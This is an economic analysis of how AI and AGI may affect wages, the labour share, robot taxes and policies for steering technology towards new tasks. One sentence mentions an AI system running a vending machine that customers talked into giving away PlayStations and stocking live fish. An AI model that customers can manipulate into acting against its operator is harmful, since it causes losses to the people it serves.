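Restrepo, who helped write the 2018 model, has since studied an economy in which people no longer have an advantage in any task. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the knowledge of how to turn computing power, or "compute", into every kind of useful work, including physical work through machines. This definition covers all work that anybody could value, so it includes any new tasks.

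He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy or advancing science, has to expand for the economy to keep growing, while supplementary work, such as crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics, does not. As compute accumulates, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work. People may keep doing some supplementary work, because using compute for it would be a waste.

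Wages in this economy do not go to zero. If replicating an hour of a nurse's most demanding work takes compute worth $40, then an hour of the nurse's time is worth up to $40, since it frees that compute for something else. But it can't be worth more, because the hospital would use the compute. Work that stays entirely with people pays less than this ceiling, which is why nobody has bothered to automate it. Pay therefore stops growing with output, and the labour share can be no higher than

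human compute / (human compute + machine compute)

where human compute is the amount needed to replicate everybody's work. As machine compute grows without limit, the share goes to zero.

Restrepo's own figures suggest that this could take decades. He puts the world's computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second, and a human brain's at between 10^16 and 10^18. Eight billion brains at the lower figure come to 8 × 10^25, so machine capacity would have to grow 80,000-fold to match them. It has grown about a thousandfold since 2007, and at that pace it would take about another three decades. The estimate could be far off in either direction, because doing a job may take much less computation than a brain performs, or much more.

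In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reach a gloomier result about pay. They model work as many tiny tasks of differing complexity, with machines able to do increasingly complex ones. If there is no limit to how complex human tasks can be, and enough of the work is very complex, people always have something to do and wages may rise forever. If the human brain sets a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse.

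Korinek and Suh simulate cases with and without a limit on task complexity. In their "business as usual" scenario, there is no limit, and the share of tasks left to people shrinks at a steady rate. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes two other scenarios, in which full automation takes twenty years or five, based on the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's guesses about when AGI will arrive. In the twenty-year scenario, wages grow at first, then collapse before machines can do everything. Wages can also fall earlier if automation advances faster than the supply of machines grows, because displaced workers then crowd into the remaining tasks without enough equipment.

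Restrepo proves that total wages after AGI are at least as high as before it, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. A hypothetical workshop shows how both can be right. Its product takes ten steps to make and sells for $100. Each of its 100 workers can do any one step in an hour. Its machines can do 1,900 steps an hour in total, but only steps that engineers have automated.

| Steps machines can do | Units made per hour | Hourly wage | Workers' share of income |
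|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | $10 | 100% |
| 5 | 20 | $20 | 100% |
| 9 | 100 | $100 | 100% |
| 10 | 200 | $10 | 5% |

Until machines can do the last of the ten steps, output depends on the workers, so the idle machines earn nothing and pay rises tenfold, from $10 to $100. In a real economy, machines would earn something throughout. Once machines can do the tenth step, an hour of human work is worth the same as one machine step, and pay falls back to $10. With ten times as many machines, the wage would still be $10 and the workers' share of income would be 0.5%.

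Restrepo's theorem guarantees that pay after AGI will be at least as high as in an economy with no compute, because, he argues, workers could always produce as they did before. It does not show that pay will exceed what people earn today, when machines already make much of their work more valuable. His argument also fails if production needs something else in limited supply, such as land, because people working the old way would have to compete for it. Korinek and Suh likewise find that scarce resources that nobody can reproduce may make the fall in wages worse.

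A new task would raise pay in the workshop sharply, but only until machines could do it too. Suppose somebody invents an eleventh step that only people can do, and customers will pay $150 for the improved product. Each worker then earns $50 an hour, which is $150 less the value of the ten machine steps. Once machines can do the eleventh step, pay falls to about $14. That is still more than $10, because everything now made is worth more.

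How abruptly this happens depends on what limits automation, and Restrepo describes two extremes. If AI systems can do the work but compute is scarce, firms automate gradually, starting with the tasks that need the least compute, and total wages rise throughout. If compute is plentiful but AI capabilities are limited, each advance takes effect at once. Workers whose tasks can't yet be automated earn large premiums, then lose them suddenly when the last of those tasks is automated. New tasks would stay with people longer in the first case, because firms would have better uses for their compute.

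Governments could also reserve some work for people by law. Korinek and Suh simulate "nostalgic jobs", such as those of priests and judges, which society keeps for humans although machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages keep growing even after full automation is possible. Such a law removes Restrepo's ceiling. If people keep spending a tenth of their income on services that only humans may provide, the workers who provide them receive a tenth of total income as the economy grows.

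Reserving tasks for workers reduces output. In the workshop, reserving the tenth step would keep the wage at $100 but hold production at 100 units instead of 200, or instead of 1,910 with ten times as many machines. Korinek and Suh similarly find that slowing automation can bring workers large gains while giving up a growing fraction of output. Nottingham is wary of this idea because he sees it as a way for people already in protected jobs to collect unearned income at everyone else's expense.

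### Evidence from late 2026

In February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues accepted that AI would replace some experts, but expected that in many more cases it would prove "more effective at collaboration than at automation". They argue that a tool has to be almost flawless to replace a worker, but not to advise one. A stethoscope, for example, makes a doctor better without diagnosing anyone. As an example of unreliable AI, they mention a system that ran a vending machine and let customers talk it into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish.

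AI has improved a great deal since then. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time by how long they would take a skilled person. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that this length is doubling about every 3.6 months on its mostly software-based tasks. It was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the same pace, they would reach a working year of 2,000 hours in a little under two years.

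An AI tool that succeeds only half the time can still replace most of an expert's time if checking its work is quick. Suppose a task takes a programmer 27 hours, and checking an AI's attempt takes two. If each attempt has an even chance of success, the AI needs two attempts on average, so the programmer spends four hours instead of 27. Acemoglu and colleagues could fairly call this collaboration, since the programmer still decides what is good enough. But the employer needs about 85% fewer programmer hours for the same work, and programmers as a group lose out unless customers order nearly seven times as much of it.

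METR's results are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. In a hospital or on a building site, a mistake can be expensive and hard to spot, and much of the work is physical. The three economists see the most potential for pro-worker AI in these jobs. For new computer tasks whose answers software can check, the results suggest that the delay before AI learns them is already short.

The evidence from the labour market is less clear. *1m+ missing jobs* (Axios, November 2026) describes a report by RAISE US and the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend would predict. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. The report points to AI as a possible cause.

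The gap depends on how well the old trend predicts what would have happened, and white-collar hiring could have fallen back anyway after its post-pandemic boom. The decline also began when AI could do far less than it can now. If AI is responsible, the finding matters for new tasks because much of the new work since 1980 has gone to professionals with degrees, and young people have been more likely than others to do it. Firms that stop hiring graduates would therefore cut off the usual route into new work.

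National income data are also inconclusive. The official labour share reached a record low in the second quarter of 2026, but the forecaster Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, disputes that AI has lowered it. He wrote that more than three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, labour's share had not declined "when correctly measured".

Advocates of pro-worker AI could answer the AGI objection by arguing that policy should prepare for several futures, since nobody knows how quickly AI will advance. A government that assumed full automation was close would neglect new tasks, and if it were wrong, workers would lose decades of better-paid work.

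Marginal Revolution's *How Much Redistribution Will AI Require?* (2026) shows how much outcomes could differ within ten years. In a pessimistic scenario based on Acemoglu's views, AI displaces few tasks, the economy grows by 2.1% a year and the labour share falls to 56.6%. Workers then need transfers worth 2.7% of GDP to avoid losing out. In an optimistic scenario, automation also brings new tasks for people, growth reaches 4.1% a year and the labour share falls to 51.4%, but workers gain without any transfer. Their total income after ten years is about 10% higher than in the pessimistic scenario, although new tasks don't keep pace with automation in either.

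The reply is a persuasive argument against relying on a single forecast, but it doesn't show that new tasks would protect workers from AGI. Creating new tasks helps workers if AI learns slowly, or if compute is scarce enough that firms leave the work to people. If AI learns new tasks immediately, creating more of them does little for pay, and that is when workers would need the most help. For that case, Restrepo suggests a universal income and public ownership of compute, with the returns shared as a country might share the income from its land.

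## How to weigh the labour share against total output

A country could have prosperous workers and a labour share close to zero if it owned the computers running its AI and paid every citizen a dividend from them. Whether a low labour share is bad therefore depends on why people want a high one.

### Four goals behind one number

People who call for a higher labour share may want higher wages for workers, a larger fraction of income for workers as a matter of fairness, less inequality between people, or more power for workers over employers and governments. A policy can achieve one of these goals and fail at the others.

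If the aim is higher wages, wages are a better measure than the labour share, because automation can lower that share and still raise average pay. A larger labour share is an odd final aim, because a government could achieve it by banning machines that make everybody better off. The remaining reasons to care about the labour share are inequality and power, which it measures only indirectly.

How well the labour share tracks inequality depends on who owns the capital. Suppose the richest tenth of households receive 25% of all wages and 70% of all income from capital. When the labour share is 60%, they receive 43% of total income, and when it falls to 48%, they receive about 48%. Each one-point fall in the labour share raises their share of total income by 0.45 of a point, because their share of capital income is 45 points higher than their share of wages. If they received only 25% of capital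 income, a fall in the labour share would not change their share of total income.

Capital ownership is very uneven. Acemoglu and colleagues rely on this when they argue that automation increases inequality both by widening the gaps between workers and by moving income from workers to owners. Autor and Kausik write that a falling labour share "necessarily" increases inequality, but that is true only while ownership stays as uneven as it is now and pay does not become more equal.

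The labour share is only a rough guide to workers' power. A cleaning company may spend 80% of its revenue on wages, yet its cleaners have little leverage because the company can easily replace them. An oil refinery may spend 10% on wages, but a few dozen operators can shut the plant by walking out. The connection is stronger for a whole country, where a small group that receives most of the income can spend heavily on politics.

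### Two economies

Economy A produces 100 and pays 60% of it to workers. Economy B produces 120 and pays its workers 48%. Both have the same number of workers, who work the same hours. Workers receive 60 in A and 57.6 in B, while capital owners receive 40 in A and 62.4 in B. Although the labour share is 12 points lower in B, its workers receive only 4% less than those in A, and its capital owners receive 56% more.

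Choosing between A and B requires a view on how much a unit of capital income counts compared with a unit of wages. If that weight is v, B is better when

57.6 + 62.4 × v > 60 + 40 × v

which means that v must be above about 0.11. Someone who values an owner's dollar at a fifth of a worker's dollar should therefore choose B. But it is quite possible to hold a view that favours A. Economists often assume that a 1% rise in income is worth the same to everyone, so that a dollar is worth a tenth as much to a person with ten times the income. On that assumption, A is better if the typical capital owner has more than about nine times a typical worker's income.

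Workers would prefer B if they owned more than about 11% of the capital in both economies, the same figure of 0.11 as above. If they owned a quarter, for example, their total income would be 70 in A and 73.2 in B.

Alternatively, the government of B could tax capital income at 3.8% and give the money to workers, bringing them back to the 60 they had in A. Even if half the money were lost to administration and avoidance, the rate would be only 7.7%. Giving workers 60% of B's income, rather than just the 60 they had in A, would require a tax of 23%.

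These results are sensitive to how much more B produces. The labour share in B is 48% in every row of the table.

| Output of B | Workers receive | Owners receive | Tax on capital income that gives workers 60 | Weight on capital income above which B is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 50.4 | 54.6 | 17.6% | 0.66 |
| 110 | 52.8 | 57.2 | 12.6% | 0.42 |
| 120 | 57.6 | 62.4 | 3.8% | 0.11 |
| 130 | 62.4 | 67.6 | None needed | B is better at any weight |

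A labour share of 48% leaves workers worse off if it comes with 5% more output, but better off if it comes with 30% more. A government that knew only the labour share could not tell whether workers had gained or lost.

### If nobody levies the tax

B's workers gain nothing from a tax that B could levy but hasn't. *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications*, an earlier paper on AI and redistribution, argues that if markets are perfect and redistribution costs nothing, a government can always ensure that technological progress makes everybody better off. The paper also notes that the real world does not meet these conditions, so progress will generally leave some people worse off unless a government redistributes.

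Suppose workers in A have to decide whether to let their economy become B. If the government promises only to make up their loss, they have nothing to gain and should refuse if they have any doubt about the promise. If it instead promises them 60% of B's income, they will receive 72 if it keeps its word and 57.6 if it doesn't. Accepting then raises their expected income if the chance that the government keeps its word is better than one in six.

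There is good reason to doubt such promises. Capital owners in B have 56% more money to spend opposing the tax, and each new parliament can repeal it, whereas wages don't depend on a vote.

But this argument also counts against steering. A government too weak to pass a 4% tax on capital income would probably struggle to push the same companies towards less profitable technologies. The best reply is that steering can begin before owners become richer and workers become easier to replace, whereas the need for redistribution comes afterwards.

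### The case for leaving production alone

The production efficiency theorem, published by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees in 1971, holds that even when a government has to rely on taxes that distort people's choices, it should let firms produce as much as possible and redistribute afterwards. *Optimal Inefficient Production* lists some of the policies that economists have based on the theorem, such as free trade, equal taxes on all industries and no taxes on goods that firms buy from one another. Robots are among those goods, so the theorem implies that they should not be taxed.

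For the two economies, this advice means choosing B and taxing it, because B's output is large enough to give workers everything A's could, with some left over.

Costinot and Werning (2018) explain in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* that the theorem requires a government that can either pay each person a different lump sum or tax every good and every kind of labour at its own rate. Under the second option, a tax office would have to charge a welder and a bookkeeper on the same salary different rates, depending on whose work robots had replaced. Real income taxes depend on how much people earn and hardly at all on their occupation.

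### Why the best robot tax is small

*Should Robots Be Taxed?* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2017) shows why this limit matters. In its model, robots replace routine workers and help non-routine workers. The government can see what people earn but not which type of worker they are.

Suppose a welder earns $25 an hour and an engineer earns $75. To help welders, the government offers a subsidy to anyone who earns $1,000 a week. A welder has to work 40 hours to earn that, but an engineer can do it in about 13 hours, collect the subsidy and take the rest of the week off. The larger the subsidy, the more engineers will do this, so the government has to keep it low. A tax on robots raises welders' pay and lowers engineers', so engineers have less to gain from doing this and the government can offer a larger subsidy. But the tax also leads firms to use fewer robots than would be efficient.

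In a 2020 revision of the paper, Rebelo and colleagues fitted the model to the American economy and calculated the best tax on robots for each decade. It was 5.1% in the decade from 2018, 2.2% in the next, 0.6% in the one after, and then zero. The tax ends because workers in the model choose an occupation when they are young and cannot change it. Once those who chose routine work before robots became cheap have retired, the government has more reason to encourage the young to train for something else than to protect routine pay.

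The plan also depends on the government keeping its promise not to tax robots again. In every later decade, the government could do better by breaking that promise to help whoever was then in routine work. But if young people expected this, fewer of them would train.

Costinot and Werning reached similar figures with a different method, a formula that needs only a few measurable quantities, chiefly the effect of robots on pay at different points on the wage scale. Using evidence from American labour markets, they put the best robot tax between 1% and 3.7%, and the best tariff on Chinese imports between 0.03% and 0.11%. The robot tax is higher because robots had a similar effect on wages to imports but are a much smaller part of the economy, so taxing them distorts less production. In MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, Costinot called the best taxes "modest", and Werning said they had begun with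 "all the potential ingredients for this to be a big tax".

A modest tax on automation would not prevent most of it. If a robot does a job for 30% less than a person, a 5.1% tax cuts the saving to about 26%, and the firm still buys the robot. The tax stops only "so-so" machines that save less than about 5%, and blocking them reduces output very little.

Two further results from Costinot and Werning count against steering. In one version of their model, the government cares only about the worst-off person and cheaper machines make inequality worse, yet the best tax on those machines falls as they improve. They also find that a government that has set the right tax on the use of robots has no further reason to tax or subsidise innovation, even if new technology hurts low-paid workers most. Such a government should welcome each improvement for the output it adds.

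In both papers' models, firms that make robots earn no profit, so there is no class of capital owners to tax. This omission matters a great deal for the labour share. The robot taxes reduce inequality between groups of workers, so a government worried about the gap between workers and owners would need other evidence to choose between A and B.

### When taxes waste money

The strongest theoretical support for steering comes from Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, a Nobel laureate in economics. In *Steering Technological Progress* (2025), they find that steering becomes more worthwhile as the social safety net becomes less efficient. In a 2021 draft, they consider two extremes. If a government can redistribute money at no cost, it should choose the technology that produces the most and then share the proceeds. If it cannot redistribute money at all, it should give up some output to raise the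 pay of poorer people. They place real governments somewhere in between.

One of their examples, a model of automation, shows how this works. Machines do a fraction I of the economy's tasks and people do the rest. Output is

Y = (K / I)^I × (L / (1 − I))^(1 − I)

and the labour share is 1 − I. Suppose there are 40 units of machinery and 60 workers. Output is then highest, at 100, when machines do 40% of the tasks. This is also what firms choose.

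If the government holds automation to 35% of tasks, output falls by half a point. Workers gain 4.7 points and owners lose 5.2, so workers receive about 90 cents for each dollar that owners give up. Going from 35% to 30% gives workers 70 cents on the dollar. Steering therefore wastes almost nothing at first and steadily more as it goes further. A government that wants to redistribute should steer until the next step would give workers less per dollar that owners lose than a tax would, and use taxes for the rest.

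| What workers receive from each dollar taxed | Best fraction of tasks to automate | Output | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 40% | 100 | 60% |
| $0.80 | 35% | 99.5 | 65% |
| $0.61 | 30% | 97.9 | 70% |
| $0.41 | 25% | 95.1 | 75% |

The figures in the table come from applying their formula to these numbers of machines and workers. The calculation holds the stock of machinery fixed, which makes steering look better than it would be in practice, since owners who expected lower returns would invest less.

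Keeping an economy at A when it could become B costs owners 22.4 and gains workers 2.4, or 11 cents for each dollar owners lose. Steering is then the better tool only if taxes would waste almost nine-tenths of the money they raise. When B produces only 105, workers gain 66 cents for each dollar owners lose, and steering could easily do better than a badly run tax system. The case for steering is therefore good when it means giving up the least productive automation, but poor when it means giving up a fifth more output.

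Korinek and Stiglitz also find that the case for steering weakens if technology keeps reducing the value of labour. At first, falling wages make steering more attractive, because workers need more help. Past a critical point it becomes less effective, and they recommend shifting towards redistribution. For example, a technology that raises pay by 5% gives a person earning $50,000 a year another $2,500. If AI cuts that wage to $5,000, the same 5% is worth $250, and making up the lost income would take $45,000. The Institute for New Economic Thinking, which published the paper, summarises the advice as steering now while building new systems for later.

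### Taxes that leave every worker better off

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI and Policies to Mitigate* (Jackson and Kanik, 2026) gives the most detailed recent account of what redistribution would require. It divides workers into three groups by their relation to AI. The first does work that AI can replace, such as routine coding, translation or customer service. The second, which includes machine-learning engineers, is needed to build AI and is also useful elsewhere. The third, which includes nurses and teachers, neither competes with AI nor builds it.

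In the model, people make AI, so the price of AI depends on engineers' pay. As AI improves, its price falls, and the pay of the people it can replace falls with it. Engineers' pay rises faster than output because AI companies compete for them with everyone else. Nurses' pay rises in line with output, so they need no help, and the tax calculations leave them out.

The table shows the simplest case, in which there are as many replaceable workers as engineers and only engineers build AI. Output is 100 when firms first adopt AI.

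| AI productivity | Output | Total pay of replaceable workers | Total pay of engineers | Tax on engineers that keeps replaceable workers at 50 | Tax on engineers that gives both groups equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 106 | 35 | 71 | 21% | 25% |
| 4 | 125 | 25 | 100 | 25% | 38% |
| 16 | 213 | 13 | 200 | 19% | 47% |
| 100 | 505 | 5 | 500 | 9% | 50% |

As AI improves, protecting replaceable workers from any loss gets harder and then easier, because engineers' pay eventually grows so large that taxing a small part of it is enough. Sharing the gains equally requires a tax that keeps rising, so whether taxes should eventually go up or down depends on the goal. In economy B, protecting replaceable workers from loss requires a tax of 3.8%, while sharing the gains equally requires one of 23%.

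The labour share is 100% in every row of this table. People make the AI, and competition leaves its makers no profit, so all income is pay for work. Yet the two groups start out with equal pay, and one ends up with a hundred times as much as the other. A government that used the labour share to track inequality would not detect this change.

Jackson and Kanik then suppose that a single company controls AI. The company charges more than competing suppliers would, so firms adopt less AI, output is lower and replaceable workers lose less. But a tax on the company's profit cannot pay for the workers' losses at first, because the profit starts out tiny while the losses begin at once. In the simulation, the profit covers the losses only when AI is nearly six times as productive as it was when firms first adopted it. Until then, the government has to tax engineers as well. If the government capped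 the company's price at the competitive level and redistributed the gains, replaceable workers and engineers would both be better off than under the monopoly.

They also find that retraining replaceable workers as engineers does not narrow the pay gap while firms are still adopting AI. Retraining helps the workers who switch, but it also makes AI cheaper to build, which lowers the pay of those who do not.

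The model's weak point is that it assumes people work the same hours whatever the tax. Redistribution then wastes nothing, and engineers never cut their hours to collect a subsidy meant for others. The model therefore leaves out the problem that led Rebelo and colleagues to favour a robot tax, and its tax rates are best read as minimums. It also transfers income between workers, not from capital to labour. Jackson and Kanik suggest reading "engineers" broadly to include owners of other scarce things AI needs, such as chips, energy and land, which would bring the model closer to the choice between A and B.

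### Wealth, democracy and towns that lose their jobs

All these calculations count only income, but some reasons for caring about the labour share concern what happens to politics and to the places where people live.

Acemoglu and colleagues argue that concentrated wealth threatens the quality and stability of democracy, which makes the fall in the labour share a political problem as well as an economic one. The political effect depends on who owns the capital. In the discussion of a post by Trammell on full automation, one contributor worries that a high capital share would put political power in few hands, and a respondent points out that recent research has mostly studied unequal wealth or income and paid less attention to the capital share itself. The danger can also come from people other than the owners. Jackson and Kanik mention research on the American populism of the 1890s, when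 a major technological disruption led to demands for redistribution that had lasting political effects.

Autor and Kausik give the counterexample of Norway, a democracy with a public oil fund. If a similar fund owned 3.8% of the capital in economy B and paid the returns to workers, they would have the same income as in A. If it owned 23%, workers would receive 60% of B's income, even with a labour share of 48%.

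Norway is a less reassuring example of how to get there. It was an established democracy before it found oil, so its politics may be more a cause of the fund than a result of it. It also had oil, whereas a country that wants to own part of its AI industry has to buy the shares, tax the companies or take a stake in return for something they need. The contributor who replied under Trammell's post is more hopeful, arguing that governments tolerate inequality today partly because taxing productive people discourages them from working, and that this reason would disappear if robots did the work.

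The labour share captures little of the harm that job losses do to communities. It falls by the same amount whether 1,000 jobs disappear from one town or one job disappears from each of 1,000 towns. But Acemoglu and colleagues cite research that links job losses, especially those concentrated in one place, to early deaths, family breakdown and drug and alcohol abuse. The speed and location of automation therefore matter separately from its effect on the average wage.

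Money makes up for only part of such a loss. Korinek and Stiglitz argue in their 2021 draft that jobs give people identity, pride and meaning as well as income, and that firms take too little account of this because nobody pays them for it. Suppose that in moving from A to B, workers lose something they value at 3 as well as 2.4 in pay. The tax that fully compensates them then rises from 3.8% to 8.7%. That is still a small tax, so these losses strengthen the case for steering but don't settle it. Some of the jobs that machines take over are dull or dangerous, and losing those would weaken the case.

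### New tasks that do harm

Total output is also a flawed measure because it counts some harmful work as a gain. Acemoglu has argued in separate work that AI may create "bad" new tasks, such as designing algorithms that manipulate people online, which add to measured output but leave people worse off.

Suppose an economy produces 100 and pays workers 60. A new industry uses AI to keep people watching videos they later regret, and sells their attention to advertisers for 2. It pays 1.6 of this to its staff, who used to produce 1 and earn 0.6 in other jobs. Output rises to 101, total pay rises to 61 and the labour share rises to 60.4%. If the viewers' lost time and sleep are worth 3 to them, the country is worse off by 2, but none of these three measures includes the viewers' loss.

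This industry would pass every test of pro-worker technology, because the work is new, requires scarce expertise and pays better than the old jobs. The market does not correct the harm because the people harmed are not the customers. Viewers may not be able to protect themselves by leaving if all their friends use the same service.

Defensive work is harder to classify. Cybersecurity analysts, for example, are valuable to any company under attack. But if AI makes attacks easier and companies hire more analysts in response, the new jobs only restore the safety people had before. Output and the labour share may still rise.

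An automated system that manipulates viewers does the same damage as one that employs a thousand designers, and it pays no wages. That harm is a reason to discourage the activity, whether people or machines do it. Because new jobs can also do harm, a government cannot judge a programme for creating new tasks by the number of jobs or their pay.

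## Whether policy can steer AI towards new tasks

Before a government pays for new tasks, it needs a reason to think companies would create too few good ones on their own. Gans asks advocates of pro-worker AI to name that reason. Economists decided fossil fuels were a problem because nobody paid for the pollution, and he wants to know what the market fails to price with AI.

Acemoglu and colleagues give several reasons in their Hamilton Project paper why firms might build too little pro-worker AI, and other economists have added one more. There is good evidence that firms automate some jobs mainly because those jobs pay a premium, and that American taxes favour machines over people. The evidence for harm to displaced workers who cannot borrow comes from a model fitted to American data. The claims about AI companies' habits and their pursuit of AGI are suspicions. The claim that firms build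 too little pro-worker AI is no firmer, since Acemoglu and colleagues acknowledge that "no authoritative estimates exist" and rely on anecdotes.

### Automating jobs that pay a premium

When a job pays a premium, replacing the worker with a machine can cost the worker more than it saves the firm. Suppose a firm pays $27 an hour to workers who could earn $20 elsewhere. The table shows what happens at different machine costs if displaced workers find the $20 jobs.

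| Cost of the machine for an hour's work | Firm saves | Worker loses | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25.00 | $2.00 | $7.00 | −$5.00 |
| $20.00 | $7.00 | $7.00 | 0 |
| $18.90 | $8.10 | $7.00 | $1.10 |
| $5.40 | $21.60 | $7.00 | $14.60 |

The firm buys the machine in every row, although in the top row it makes the country poorer. If m is the premium (here 35%) and π is the proportion of cost that the machine saves, then

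fraction of the saving cancelled = m / ((1 + m) × π)

At a saving of 30%, the lost premium cancels 86% of the gain.

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) estimated the 35% from data on 500 groups of American workers between 1980 and 2016, in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. They measured each group's lost tasks much as the handbook chapter does, from falls in industries' labour shares, and then looked for signs that the lost jobs had paid a premium.

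Within each group, pay fell most between the 70th and 95th percentiles, as would happen if machines took the group's better jobs. If automation had simply reduced demand for the group's work, pay should have fallen by about the same percentage for its best-paid and worst-paid members. Acemoglu and Restrepo also measured the premium in three ways: how much more an industry or occupation paid similar workers, how much people lost when they were laid off, and how rarely workers quit. The groups that lost more tasks to automation moved further out of high-premium jobs.

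Some jobs pay well because they are dangerous or dull, and automating those is not wasteful. To allow for this, the two economists adjusted pay using a 1977 survey of working conditions, averaged over 49 industries. The correction is rough, but the results held after it.

They estimate that automation's cost savings raised TFP by 3% over the 36 years, but that the loss of jobs that paid a wage premium cancelled 60–90% of this, leaving a gain of 0.3–1.3%. In their model, average pay rose by about 0.5–2%, well below the 4.4% that the handbook chapter estimated for a competitive labour market. The lost premiums also account for about a fifth of the growth in pay gaps between groups that automation caused.

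The size of the waste depends on two assumptions. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume that pay in these jobs does not adjust enough to save them. A worker who could keep a $27 job by accepting $24 would undercut the $25 machine, and the economy would lose nothing. They also assume that automation saves 30% of the cost. This matters for AI because, as the bottom row of the table shows, when a machine saves 80% of the cost, the lost premium cancels only about a third of the gain. The worker still loses $7 an hour, but efficiency is no longer a reason to stop the machine.

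This is good evidence for a market failure, though a narrower one than the pro-worker case needs. It explains why firms automate too much, but automating less does not by itself create new tasks for workers.

### Displaced workers who cannot borrow

Automation usually costs money at first and pays off later. Shareholders who want a 5% return will approve a machine that costs $100 today and returns $110 in a year. But a laid-off welder who has spent his savings, and would borrow at 20% if a bank would lend to him, values that $110 at only $92 today. Firms choose the pace of automation using the shareholders' rate, so they ignore how badly displaced workers need money during the first few years.

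Beraja and Zorzi (2023), in *Inefficient Automation*, model this problem with displaced workers who take time to find new occupations, may go through unemployment or retraining, and lose some productivity when they move. Slowing automation leaves more to consume early on, when these workers are short of money. In the simplest version of the model, a tax on automation combined with help for people changing jobs can make displaced workers better off and nobody worse off.

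In the version fitted to the American economy, the best tax on automation starts at about 5%, rises to 7% over a decade and is close to zero by year 25. With the tax, half of the automation takes 22 years to happen instead of 15. The overall gain is equivalent to 0.20% more consumption, but this version leaves some people worse off. Displaced workers gain 0.80%, while other workers lose 0.19% and later generations lose 0.08%.

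The government could instead help displaced workers directly. Beraja and Zorzi calculate that wage supplements would have to be worth about $20,000 for the average displaced worker to help these workers as much as the tax would. That would cost far more than the United States budgets for its programme for workers who lose their jobs to imports.

They point out that the same reasoning applies to offshoring and to any other change that displaces people. It would also apply to a new industry that creates expert tasks while putting an old industry out of business. The model gives a reason to slow disruption, whatever its cause, for a couple of decades, but little guidance on which technologies should replace the ones a government slows.

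### A tax code that favours machines

Governments created the most measurable bias towards automation by taxing labour more heavily than equipment and software. In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimate that effective US tax rates on labour were 25.5–33.5%. Rates on software and equipment were about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax reform. About half of that decline came from rules that let firms deduct the cost of equipment from their taxable profits sooner.

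The three economists then calculated what the taxes should be if the government wanted to raise the same revenue with the least harm. They concluded that labour should bear the lower rate, because imperfections in the labour market already keep employment too low. Their alternatives to the system of the 2010s look like this:

| Reform | Tax on labour | Tax on capital | Extra tax on automation | Employment | Labour share |
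|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best taxes on labour and capital | 18.22% | 26.65% | None | +4.02% | +0.78 points |
| Automation tax alone | Unchanged | 10% | 10.15% | +1.14% | +1.93 points |
| Automation tax and lower capital tax | Unchanged | 8.39% | 12.9% | +1.59% | +2.44 points |

The automation tax in the second row blocks "so-so" machines, because firms replace people only where a machine cuts costs by more than 10.15%. But the tax applies only to tasks in which people have an advantage, and somebody has to decide which those are. The reform in the first row creates more jobs and doesn't require that judgement. Rebalancing ordinary taxes is therefore safer for a government that doubts its ability to classify technologies, even though it does less for the labour share.

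The technology think tank ITIF (2020) disputed the estimates of the two tax rates and argued that taxing machinery more would "significantly lower" wage growth. The wage argument is stronger if investors cut investment sharply when taxes rise, because workers then have less equipment and earn less. The 2020 tax study assumes that investors respond to taxes about as much as workers do. The handbook chapter, which has two of the same authors, assumes that firms can get any amount of capital at a constant cost. Under that assumption, the tax study's formulas would put the best tax on capital at zero. The case for taxing machines more therefore depends on investors' response being limited, an assumption that much of the evidence for new tasks leaves out.

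Another criticism, in the Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, is that the study ignores the useful things supermarket cashiers can do once self-checkout machines free them. This is unfair, because displaced workers in the model do move to other tasks. Employment falls in the model because the extra competition for those tasks lowers pay, and some people then choose to work less.

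Since 2020 the tax code has moved further in favour of machines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), the 2025 tax act cut the marginal effective tax rate on corporate investment in equipment from 10.8% to 3.3%, and the rate on off-the-shelf software from 20.2% to 1.8%. It did this mainly by permanently letting firms deduct the whole cost at once. The two sources calculate rates differently, so the difference between their figures would be a misleading measure of the change, but its direction is clear.

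However, the same analysis finds that spending on training staff in firm-specific skills already faces a tax rate of 1.8%, the same as software. Most of the disadvantage for labour must therefore come from taxes on wages, which a government could cut without changing the rules for investment. Research and development has a rate of −47.2%, a large subsidy that a laboratory receives whether it is trying to replace electricians or give them new work.

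Taxes may also be a weak way to change what firms build. The Congressional Research Service expects the 2025 tax changes to lower the cost of using business capital by 2.3% on average and to raise investment by about 1.4%. A 2.3% reduction would take 43 cents off the $18.90 machine, which would change few decisions about replacing a $27 worker. Undoing the act would have an equally small effect in the other direction.

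### What the advocates only suspect

Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson also blame path dependence, the tendency of companies to keep doing what they already do. An AI company that sells automation software to large employers has staff, customers and sales methods suited to that business, and a tool that made its customers' workers indispensable might compete with its main product. Start-ups do the same because they build on the big companies' systems and hope to sell to them or be bought by them. This account is plausible, but nobody has measured how many pro-worker tools path dependence prevents. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson accept that the market might eventually supply such tools if they are profitable.

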